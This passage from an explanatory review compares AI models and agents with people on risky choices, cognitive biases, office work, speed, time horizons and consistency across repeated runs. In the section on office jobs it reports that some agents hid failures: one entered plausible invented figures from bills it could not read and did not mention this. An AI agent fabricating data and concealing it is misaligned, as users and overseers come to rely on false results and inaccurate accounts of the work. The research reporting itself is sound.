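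The conversational models were also poor imitations of people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the human group of any frontier model, with a correlation of only 0.42. The reasoning models were generally further away.

Ge and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant changes affected the choices. Their order consistency score is 1 minus the average change in a choice rate when the two options swap places. Reasoning models scored close to 1, while conversational models often changed their choice when the order changed. People were much closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones.

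Frame consistency is 1 minus the average gap between how often a chooser picks an option when it is framed as a gain and how often they reject it when it is framed as a loss. People again scored higher than the conversational models, which surprised the researchers because being swayed by framing is usually thought of as a human weakness.

The definition may explain some of the surprise. Kahneman and Tversky's test changes only the description of the outcomes, whereas this one turns winnings into losses. Economicus gets a perfect score by gambling for the $5,000 and then accepting the certain loss, but so does the person in the worked example, who takes the certain money and then gambles on the loss. A cautious person who takes the certain option both times gets zero on that pair, although disliking risk isn't inconsistent. A group that splits evenly on every question also gets a perfect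 score, and in the researchers' own fit, human choices between stated losses are close to random. The measure shows that conversational models react differently from people when gains become losses, but it doesn't show that people are hard to sway with wording.

Replacing the stated odds with lists of past payoffs made every frontier model more like the human group and less like economicus. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little away from economicus, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved more, and the conversational models moved a long way. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also lost much of their resemblance to economicus, whereas the people became more like it. A short list can make the worse option look better by chance, especially when the true odds are as close as 33% and 34%, and many models were closer to economicus with 100 payoffs than with 20. But an agent that reads customer reviews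 to judge whether a phone will last is using something like a list of past payoffs, so the results for stated odds may overstate how closely agents resemble economicus in ordinary use.

Comparing different versions of the same open model offers some evidence about the cause. The standard version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved much more like economicus. Qwen3-30B and Olmo 3 7B showed the same difference between their standard and reasoning versions. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key factor.

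Olmo complicates this explanation. Its developers built the conversational version from a checkpoint of the reasoning version, saved after the first stage of fine-tuning, so the conversational version had already trained on examples of reasoning. Either its later training weakened the effect, or the reasoning versions do better because they work through each problem before answering. The paired comparison doesn't separate the effect of what a model has learned from the effect of how much it writes before answering.

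The division into two groups looks solid for these questions. It held across three different opening phrases in the prompt, with an average correlation of 0.91 between reasoning models and 0.31 between reasoning and conversational ones. But three pairs of gambles are little evidence for a general account of risk. The researchers based them on classic problems in which people tend to depart from expected value, which probably explains why the human correlation with economicus was so low. People's choices might be much closer to those of economicus in a random sample of everyday gambles.

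The fitted values are less certain than the groups. A second version of prospect theory fitted the human choices about as well but gave an estimate of 0.04 for σ instead of 0.87. The worked example therefore illustrates the theory and isn't a measurement of the average person.

### Textbook biases and copied ones

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested a wider range of biases on older models. They put 16 questions from psychology experiments to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asking each question 100 times. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Ten were about beliefs and had a correct answer, such as the probability of an event given some evidence. The researchers classed each response as rational, human-like (the mistake most people made in the original experiment) or neither. They tested no new human participants.

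The table counts the questions on which most of a large model's responses fell into each class:

| Model | Human-like, out of six preference questions | Rational, out of ten belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer and larger models gave rational answers more often on the belief questions but less often on the preference questions. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings pushes models towards human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find correct answers.

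A forecasting task gave a similar result for beliefs. Six models used charts of a random series to predict its next values. The larger models estimated fairly accurately how strongly each value depended on the one before, while the smaller ones overestimated it, as people do. When the larger models forecast five steps ahead instead of one, they also overestimated this dependence.

The researchers then tried to remove the biases. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. On three questions about prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers by about 29% and raised human-like ones by about 20%.

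The models may have copied the behaviour in the summary despite the warning. Yechiam and Tarabeih, who used invented currencies to show that a model can pick up a groundless preference, also tested whether models copy people's preferences when doing so lowers the expected payoff. In one version of their experiment, people did favour one of two equal currencies. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 could take a fixed sum in either currency or a lottery that paid ten units of one or the other. When the fixed sum was also ten, 37.5% of runs followed the human preference. When it was five, 17% still followed it, although this halved the expected payoff.

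The models next considered a series of coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7, along with a made-up report of how people had responded. Qwen's average loss aversion (λ) was 1.74 after reading that people avoided losses and about 0.93 after reading that they chased gains. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction, with averages of about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the reported sample from 43 people to 10,583 made almost no difference, although the larger sample deserves more trust.

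Abstracts of real papers had a similar effect on GPT-4o. Its λ was 1.09 with no paper to read, 1.79 after the abstract of the meta-analysis that reported 1.96, and 1.04 after the abstract that reported 1.07. But the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, so it may have followed the abstracts partly because it was told to. Obedience doesn't explain the effect of the summary that Bini and colleagues used, because their prompt told the models to do the opposite of what the summary described. In both experiments, information about human biases in an agent's context changed its choices, and a web search can easily add such information to the context.

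### Sharing a risk with a partner

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 agents a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Unlike the gambles so far, part of the game is played in pairs. The player picks one of nine locations. Locations with higher rewards also carry a higher risk of capture by a predator, and players have to learn that risk from experience. After 120 rounds alone, each player plays 60 rounds with a partner. The pair forages at the midpoint of their two choices and shares the gains and losses equally.

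All the agents ran on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. With no personality in the prompt, they chose an average location of 4.3, compared with 4.9 for people, and their choices varied about half as much. The researchers therefore wrote three personas with different attitudes to risk. The cautious agents averaged 3.1, the neutral ones 4.5 and the risk-seeking ones 7.2. The predator caught the cautious agents in about 15% of rounds and the risk-seeking ones in 58%. Changing the short persona description in the prompt shifted the average location by up to 4.1, far more than the original gap of 0.6 between agents and people.

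In pairs, both agents and people moved towards their partners on average. The bolder partner moved more among people, while the more cautious partner moved more among agents. People made larger adjustments when they were far from their partner, and they responded when the partner had just moved towards them. Agents responded only weakly to distance and showed no detectable response to the partner's last move. In a model fitted to the choices, people gave their partner's outcome a weight of 0.34 and agents gave it 0.21. For 42% of the agents, the weight was zero or negative.

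Players also divided the credit or blame after each round. People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for agents. Agents were less self-serving in assigning responsibility, even though they gave less weight to their partner when making choices. The personas may have made agents more rigid than people. No agent played with a human partner, so the results don't show how a mixed pair would behave.

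### Moral choices and the pull of "no"

Some biases are stronger in models than in people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 families with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. In dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule to bring about a better result, both groups tended to favour doing nothing (omission bias), but the models did so more strongly.

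In a second experiment, most of the models leaned towards answering "no" whatever the question was, a bias that people didn't share. A model with this bias might advise a user against reporting a colleague, but advise against keeping quiet if the question were reversed. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the patterns appeared across models, prompting methods and types of dilemma. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning and found evidence that both biases come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. These results date from 2025 and may not describe current products.

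### Why the studies disagree

These experiments could support the claim that models are more biased than people, less biased, or about the same. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. The GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro models that gave human-like answers in the study by Bini and colleagues had no long reasoning stage. Neither did the conversational models that strayed from expected value in the experiment by Ge and colleagues. A study that tests only GPT-5.1 and one that tests only GPT-4.1 could reach opposite conclusions about "AI".

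Researchers also define rationality differently. Bini and colleagues count the certain option as the rational answer to both of Kahneman and Tversky's coin-toss questions, since a rational person may dislike risk. Ge and colleagues compare everyone with a risk-neutral chooser. A consistently cautious model would do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

A famous puzzle may test a model's memory more than its judgement. Kahneman and Tversky's questions appear in many textbooks, often with the usual human answer and the rational one, and a model could reproduce either. Ge and colleagues altered the amounts in their gambles to make this less likely. None of these experiments gave the same models both a famous question and a newly written equivalent, so it's hard to say how much familiarity affects the answers.

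Answer format can matter as much as the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed the labels in a moral test from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and the models' judgements changed. They argue that earlier conclusions about the morals of language models therefore don't hold. In the gambling experiment, most models came closer to economicus when they had to add a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid the improvement. A model may favour a label or position that people ignore, so a comparison can be unfair even when both get identical wording. A fairer test would vary the labels, order and wording and average the results.

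Personas add another source of disagreement, as the foraging game shows. A study that tells a model to act as a typical retail investor and one that gives it no role test different set-ups. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, review work on simulated consumers and find that models don't follow their assigned personas consistently and sometimes act out stereotypes. They also cite findings that models are less patient than people about future rewards but more consistent when choosing between gambles, a difference that a single "bias" score would hide.

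### How far the expected-value claim holds

The claim by Zhang and colleagues is a good approximation for reasoning models that are told the odds. GPT-5.1 and its peers chose almost exactly as homo economicus would, unlike people. The claim is wrong for conversational models, and it becomes less accurate for many reasoning models when they have to infer the odds from past outcomes. The experiments also used short questions with about two options, and none tested an agent on a long task in which it had to discover the options itself.

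Zhang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but Ge and colleagues' tests of the Olmo models after each stage of training suggest a different cause. When the odds were stated, the reasoning versions already chose in much the same way before reinforcement learning, which had no systematic effect. The five-part model also allows agents to deviate only because of noise in the environment or deliberate exploration. Swapping the order of two gambles is neither, yet it changed the choices of every frontier conversational model in the experiment to some degree.

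Perfectly maximising expected value would not always serve the agent's owner either. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that mental shortcuts often work well and that a bias should be judged by its results. Caution should be judged the same way. Home insurance usually has a negative expected value, because premiums have to cover the insurer's costs as well as its claims. Households buy it anyway because they could not afford to rebuild after a fire, whereas an agent that considered only expected value would cancel the policy.

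## How the same work gets done, and how fast

Deciding is often the quick part of a job. Once a manager decides to check last year's expense claims, somebody has to find the files, read the receipts and enter the numbers in a spreadsheet. According to the five-part model, agents do such work at a predictable speed, unlike people.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares recordings of people and agents doing the same office jobs. The agents followed mostly the same steps in a fraction of the time, but they did much of the work badly, and some invented data.

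### Sixteen office jobs

The researchers used a US government database of occupations to pick five skills that computer work often requires: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimate that these cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in 287 American occupations. They left out communication and decision-making because they wanted to study workers acting alone.

The researchers then chose 16 jobs that use these skills, such as checking attendance records, matching invoices, drafting a job description and designing a company's landing page. Most came from an existing set of test tasks in a simulated software company. A program checked the work on each job at several milestones and gave partial credit.

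Three freelancers from the marketplace Upwork did each of the 16 jobs, for a total of 48 people. All had relevant training and current experience, and they could use any software they liked, including AI. Four agent set-ups each did all 16 jobs: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. These agents date from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

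### Turning recordings into workflows

A recording tool saved the freelancers' mouse and keyboard actions, with a screenshot for each. The average human session contained 5,831 actions, because the tool logged every keystroke and scroll separately. Merging consecutive keystrokes and scrolls reduced the average to 981. The average agent run had 34 actions, but a single agent action can type an entire file, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

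It's hard to tell what someone is doing from a single keystroke, so Wang and colleagues wrote software that turns a recording into a workflow, a sequence of steps that each have a purpose. The software compares each screenshot with the next, pixel by pixel, and treats a large change as a possible boundary between steps. Switching from a browser to a code editor causes a large change, but so does zooming in on a page, so a language model merges neighbouring segments that belong together. For example, widening columns, making a header bold and adding borders become one step, "apply formatting to data sheet". The model then groups small steps into larger ones until a single step covers the whole job.

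To compare two workers, the researchers use a model to match the steps in their workflows, then correct the matches by hand. If four of a person's five steps match three of an agent's four, then seven of the nine steps match, or 78%. They separately count how many of the matched steps come in the same order.

The researchers had a model check whether the actions in each step fitted its label and whether neighbouring steps were distinct. Average scores ranged from 84% to 98%, and human checks substantially agreed with the model's. But the labels have a serious weakness, which Wang and colleagues describe. When an agent invented data for five receipts, the label for that step could still be about extracting data from the receipts, because it repeated the user's instruction. A matched step therefore shows only that both workers appeared to attempt the same thing.

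### The same steps with different tools

By this measure, agents and people shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the matched steps came in the same order. The 83.0% is an average across the five skills, and the share ranged from 90.0% for engineering to 72.1% for design. The design figure was not significantly above 50%, which the researchers treated as chance.

The appendix gives a lower figure, 74.6%, for all person-agent pairs. The match was 84.4% when the agent reached the end of the job and the person used no AI, so the headline figure seems to describe the more successful agents better than the whole group. Two people matched on 83.5% of steps. Two agents matched on only 70.2%, largely because some agents got much further through the jobs than others.

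People and agents used very different tools for these steps. People used Excel, interactive notebooks, PowerPoint and an AI slide-maker called Gamma to analyse stock data and present the results. The agents wrote programs in 93.8% of their runs, and at least some of the exceptions were OpenHands runs that got stuck looking for files before the main work began.

The agents programmed even when the work was visual. To design a landing page, people browsed templates and moved elements around a canvas, while the OpenHands agent wrote HTML or drew a picture with Python commands. Within each matched step, agents shared 34.9% of the smaller steps with people who also wrote programs and 7.1% with people who didn't.

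The choice of tool affects how workers notice mistakes. Someone who builds a slide in PowerPoint sees each change as it happens, whereas someone who writes a program to build it has to open the result to see it. Skilled freelancers checked their work more often when they used programs, and some agents also checked their files after creating them. Unlike agents, people often went back to the instructions during a long job. An agent's instructions normally stay in its context, so it has less need to look them up, but it may still fail to follow them.

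People also did work that nobody had asked for. Two of the three freelancers who designed a landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, and none of the agents did. The scoring programs may not reward such extras, so the scores may understate how much a client would prefer the human work.

### Speed and quality

On jobs that agents and people both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. The times for ChatGPT Agent and Manus could be off by up to a minute because those products don't show exact timestamps, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. OpenHands cost $0.94 per job with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude, while the freelancers charged $24.79 on average.

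The scores are much less favourable to the agents:

| Skill | Number of jobs | People's average score | Agents' average score | Best agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 4 | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% (Manus) |
| Engineering | 4 | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
| Computation | 4 | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% (Manus) |
| Writing | 2 | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
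| Design | 2 | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% (ChatGPT Agent) |
| All jobs | 16 | 84.6% | 47.3% | 53.0% (Manus) |

Wang and colleagues write that the agents' success rates were "32.5–49.5% lower" than people's, but their appendix uses the same range to compare the agents' success with their progress through the jobs. In the paper's scores, the four agents were between 31.6 and 50.1 percentage points below the human average. An average can also hide complete failure at one kind of work. Manus had the highest overall score of any agent but scored zero in engineering.

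The engineering scores were low even though developers have put so much effort into programming agents, possibly because the jobs involved setting up software, starting servers and logging in to websites as well as writing code. The writing jobs were a quarterly report and a job description, which both have a standard structure, so the near-human score on them may not extend to less predictable writing.

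Some agents hid their failures. One was supposed to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet but could not read the bills. It entered plausible made-up numbers and did not mention this in its written reasoning. Another had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched for the reports on the web. Those reports were public, but if the user had supplied a company's private accounts, a web search could have produced figures from the wrong documents.

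Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage fabrication when it rewards an agent for producing a file but doesn't check how the agent made it. They didn't test this explanation or report how often fabrication happened. In one case, they fixed the problem by giving an agent a workflow from a person who had done the bills job. The agent then looked at the bills one at a time and entered the figures correctly.

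A fast agent saves time overall only if its mistakes take less time to deal with than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates the break-even point by dividing the minutes saved per task by the number of extra defects per task that reach the user. If a tool makes each task 18 minutes shorter but three more tasks in every hundred reach the user with a defect, it is worth using as long as the average defect takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with. If an agent saves 53 minutes on a one-hour job but delivers 30 more faulty files per hundred than a person would, the break-even point is 53/0.3, or about 177 minutes per faulty file. A badly formatted table probably takes less time than that to deal with, but an invented expense figure that reaches the tax authorities could take far more.

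About a quarter of the freelancers in the study used AI in their own work. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who handed it the whole job worked 17.7% slower, because they spent so much time checking and repairing the result. This is weak evidence that full automation slows people down, because judging by the percentages, only about three people were in the slower group, and Wang and colleagues think they may have been less skilled to begin with.

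Dividing a job's steps between a person and an agent worked better in one trial. Manus had failed a data-analysis job because it could not get through the file-sharing website. After a person fetched the files, Manus did the analysis correctly and finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

### Comparisons from 2026

In October 2026, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues published a newer direct comparison, covering 30 everyday computer tasks, 16 people (eight sighted and eight blind) and two agent set-ups. They labelled computer sessions at several levels, from single inputs to goals, and scored the similarity of recurring patterns of action from 0 to 100. For clicks and keystrokes, an agent with a mouse and keyboard scored 42.8 for similarity to sighted people, who scored 86.2 for similarity to one another. For methods, such as searching or editing, the scores were 73.5 and 76.8.

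This supports the 2025 study's main finding that people and agents follow similar steps but carry them out differently. Uninterrupted typing made up 27.1% of the agent's activity and 10.4% of sighted people's, partly because agents often type a long web address or command where a person would click through the interface. In 96.7% of its sessions, the agent ended with the same goal as most people on that task, but it often left out secondary goals such as looking for help or closing extra windows.

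The comparison is more recent than the agents in it. Its recordings come from *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), where the stronger of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, completed 78.3% of 60 tasks. The later analysis doesn't compare how long people and agents took, either.

Other evidence suggests that the gap in quality remained in spring 2026. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts who could use agents as assistants clearly outperformed agents working alone on office tasks with many related files. Because the experts had AI help, the result shows the value of keeping a person involved but not how well the experts would have done by themselves.

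### Where the time goes

Zhang and colleagues offer two security cases in support of the five-part model. One is a test of defensive coding in which they timed each stage. An agent and human engineers each wrote a program to analyse network traffic. The agent took 68.2 seconds and the engineers took 615, but the engineers also used a language model.

| Stage | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 17 seconds | 15 seconds |
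| First check | 8.2 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Revision | 17 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Final check | 26 seconds | 180 seconds |

Both the people and the agent used AI to write the code, although Zhang and colleagues present the result as a contrast between a person and an agent. The people were two seconds faster at writing the code, and the agent's nine-minute lead came entirely from checking and revision. The agent ran automatic checks, while the people read the code, refined it and ran it again. The people also adapted their program to its environment, so they may have done more work in the extra time. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many errors either side missed, so it is impossible to tell whether that time was wasted.

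The total time for an agent's job depends on much more than how fast the model produces text. A rough formula is

*T* = *N*(*n*/*v* + *s* + *d*) + *W*.

*N* is the number of times the agent runs its loop, including retries. In each round, the server takes *s* seconds to queue the request and process the context, the model produces *n* tokens at *v* tokens per second, and the tool runs for *d* seconds. *W* is the time the agent spends waiting for a person.

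*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing software that they could run and look at as well as edit. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 38 responses of about 204 tokens each. It used 8.7 minutes of agent time per successful repair, and GPT-6 Astra used 7.2. No people did these repairs for comparison.

Suppose that a repair takes 38 rounds of 200 tokens, plus ten more rounds because an attempt fails. The model produces 80 tokens per second after a two-second delay, each tool call takes five seconds, and the agent waits 15 minutes for someone to approve the final change. (All these figures are invented for the example.)

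| Part of the elapsed time | Calculation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 48 × 200/80 | 120 |
| Waiting for the model to start | 48 × 2 | 96 |
| Running tools | 48 × 5 | 240 |
| Waiting for a person | 15 × 60 | 900 |
| Total | | 1,356 |

The job takes 22.6 minutes. The agent works for 7.6 of them and spends the other 15 waiting for a person to answer. A model that produced text twice as fast would save one minute, and avoiding the failed attempt would save about a minute and a half. If the person answered after five minutes, the job would take ten minutes less.

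Human work includes waiting time. *Tendem* (2026), which describes a service that combines AI with human workers, separates the time needed to connect a customer with a worker from the time spent on the task. In interviews for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), people who run agents at companies said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than assigning the job to a colleague, especially when the team is short of staff. Some collect requests and run them hourly or overnight. An agent's advantage in these companies may therefore come as much from being available as from working quickly.

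### When agents are slower

*OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that agents working through windows and menus could take tens of minutes on tasks that a human expert might finish in a couple of minutes. One agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs.

*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents took 5 to 50 times as long as experts on tasks in professional software, such as tracing an object in an image editor. The paper gives two main reasons. Most agents inspect the screen and plan again before every action, while an expert already knows the procedure. Agents also often don't recognise when a task is beyond them and keep trying until they run out of attempts. Liu and colleagues built an agent that explored each program in advance and stored what worked. It could then plan a whole task at once and stop early if it had already failed at something similar.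 They report that this closed about 80% of the speed gap.

These results are consistent with the finding that agents took 88.3% less time. The agents in that study avoided most of the clicking by writing programs, and the comparison covered only jobs they completed. Liu and colleagues timed failures as well as successes. Their human experts had practised the tasks beforehand, while the freelancers in the other study were new to theirs. Whether an agent is faster than a person depends on the tools it can use and on which person it replaces.

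The interface also affects people and agents in similar ways. In the October 2026 comparison, the agent using a screen reader, software that blind people use to hear what is on the screen, took 3.0 times as many actions as the agent using a mouse. Blind participants took 2.9 times as many as sighted ones.

Agent times also vary far more than the five-part model suggests. In *Building the Web for Agents* (2025), agents that worked from images of web pages took from 4.25 seconds to more than 21 minutes, depending partly on the number of steps. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), agents matched passages of classical texts with their translations. The median text took 80 seconds, but the slowest tenth took more than 3.8 minutes each. Some of that variation probably came from the texts themselves, so a user might be able to predict part of it, but knowing the hardware and the model isn't enough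 to predict when a particular job will finish.

An agent's delay of a few minutes rarely matters when a person would take hours to do the same task, but delay matters a great deal in conversation. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that developers of voice agents described it as their biggest challenge.

### Many copies at once

A company with a thousand expense reports to check can run a hundred copies of the same agent at once. If each report takes 7.6 minutes, one copy needs about 127 hours to check them all, while a hundred copies need 76 minutes, provided that the company's servers can handle the load. Running more copies increases the number of reports checked per hour but doesn't shorten the time each one takes. A hundred people could divide the work in the same way, but a company can't hire them at short notice for an hour's work.

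In the project with classical texts, a workflow that added an audit to the agent's work took a median of 135 seconds per text and 25.1 hours for all 452 texts. The researchers ran four tasks at a time, which could cut the wait to about 6.3 hours at best.

Copies of an AI agent can speed up a single job only if it splits into parts that don't depend on one another. If four minutes of a ten-minute job have to happen in order, even a thousand copies can't finish it in less than four minutes. Debugging often has to happen in order, because fixing one fault reveals the next.

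METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tests a new model by running an agent six times on each task in its collection, or about 1,000 runs in total. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated with new results in May 2026, these runs should in theory take about a day. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks and runs have to start again, and because several people review any run in which the agent may have cheated. Running more copies of the agent would do little to shorten these delays and could easily produce more results than the reviewers can handle.

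A larger output can also create more work later. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how faster first drafts can slow down a whole workflow when errors get past review and someone has to correct them. A company that counts only the average time saved per draft would miss this slowdown.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon doesn't measure the agent's speed. An agent with a two-hour horizon might complete a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

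To find the horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks from these fields as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. METR then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

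METR's calculation doesn't include the agent's own running time. An agent that solved a task in ten minutes would get the same credit as one that took three hours, as long as both stayed within the limits of the test. METR says that agents are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully", mainly because they take fewer actions and often write a whole program in one go. It doesn't publish exact times, because they depend so much on the scaffold and on which company hosts the model.

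The horizon doesn't measure how much work an agent can do either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or copies of an agent could divide them up. A task counts as long only if the worker must keep building on earlier results.

METR expects an agent with a two-hour horizon to fail half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, so the agent can't necessarily take over everything a person does in less time than that. In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The people who set the human times were also new to each task, which makes them closer to freelancers than to employees who know the project. An employee might need much less time for the same work.

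Horizons for programming tasks may not hold for other computer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on tasks in ordinary software and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, as METR's approach would suggest, but their failures were less closely related to human time. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, and so were 44.4% of those that take less than 30 minutes. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of reading and operating a screen. A manager who gave agents only short jobs would therefore still be giving them many that they are likely to get wrong.

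## Whether the same situation produces the same behaviour

If METR predicts that an agent will succeed on two-hour tasks half the time, that could describe two different kinds of agent. One might complete the same half of the tasks on every attempt and fail the rest. Another might have a 50% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A manager could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but would have to check everything the second one did.

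Under the five-part model, agents are predictable. Zhang and colleagues write that agents' reliability is "rooted in formal determinism" and that an agent departs from its usual behaviour only because of detectable program errors or sensor noise. Giving an agent the same task several times would test this claim.

### Result, path, cost and wording

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure how consistent agents are. Four of its measures, each scored from 0 to 1, are relevant here.

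Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If the agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts, its score is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is designed to ignore ability. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (Lee and Park, 2026) also notes that an agent can be consistently wrong. The score tends to be slightly too high when there are few attempts. An agent with an exactly even chance of success should score 0, but over five attempts it would average 0.2 by luck.

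Two runs can also reach the same result by different paths. One path score compares how often each type of action appears in the two runs. The other compares the order of the actions. It is calculated by dividing the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracting the result from 1. Suppose an agent searches, reads and books on Monday, then reads, searches and books on Tuesday. The runs score 1 for the mix of actions, which is identical, but only 1/3 for order, because two of the three steps have to change.

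To score how consistently an agent uses resources such as money and time, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each resource's use across runs by its mean. They average these ratios and take exp(−average). If runs cost a dollar on average with a standard deviation of 50 cents, the score for money alone is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

The score for rewording is the agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent can score well even when rewording changes its results on many tasks. If replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan" makes the agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, its accuracy stays the same and it scores a perfect 1.

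Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. All the models, including the newest, were only modestly consistent in their outcomes. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Their costs varied widely, especially on the assistant tasks. Some models were much more sensitive to rewording than others, and many handled a broken tool better than a paraphrased task.

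Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to do the same task. Across 24 months of releases, overall reliability (a combined score that also covers tool failures and how well an agent judges its own chances of success) improved much less than accuracy. Each set of tasks used only one scaffold, so another scaffold might have given different results.

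Whether an agent should vary its approach depends on the task. Someone who asks for ten advertising slogans may want the agent to try something new each time, but an auditor who has to approve a refund procedure will want it to follow the same steps in the same order.

### Eight successes in a row

A company that uses an agent every day needs it to keep succeeding. The paper that introduced the airline tasks also introduced a measure of this, pass^k, which is the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. It's easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. As *k* increases, pass^k falls while pass@k rises.

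If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. To estimate pass^k, the probability that *k* attempts all succeed, researchers run a task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and divide the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate for two in a row is 28/45, or about 62%.

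The 17% figure also assumes that every task has the same 80% chance. Here are three agents that all succeed 80% of the time on average:

| How the agent does on 100 tasks | Average success | Share of tasks with eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance on every task | 80% | 17% |
| 60 tasks always succeed and 40 succeed half the time | 80% | 60% |
| 80 tasks always succeed and 20 never do | 80% | 80% |

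Real agents are rarely like the one in the top row. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, an April study, ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop software. Multiplying the average success rate by itself badly underestimates how often all three runs succeeded:

| Model | Success on one run | Three successes if every task were equally likely | Three successes observed |
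|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% |

Over ten runs, the GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. On the roughly 42% that it solved in some runs but not others, the user's result depended on which run they got.

*Unsatz* (2026) tested scientific discovery in simulated worlds and found that the result of an agent's first attempt at a world helped predict its later results. Two leading agents succeeded in 34 of 40 further attempts at worlds they had solved the first time, but in only 12 of 40 at worlds they had initially failed to solve.

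Repeated attempts at the same task can be independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared a model's repeated rough numerical estimates for the same question. After subtracting the model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. So if an agent succeeds 80% of the time on one particular task, it's reasonable to calculate its chance of succeeding eight times in a row as 0.8⁸. This calculation doesn't work with an average success rate across tasks, because the chance of success can differ from task to task.

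### How often results change

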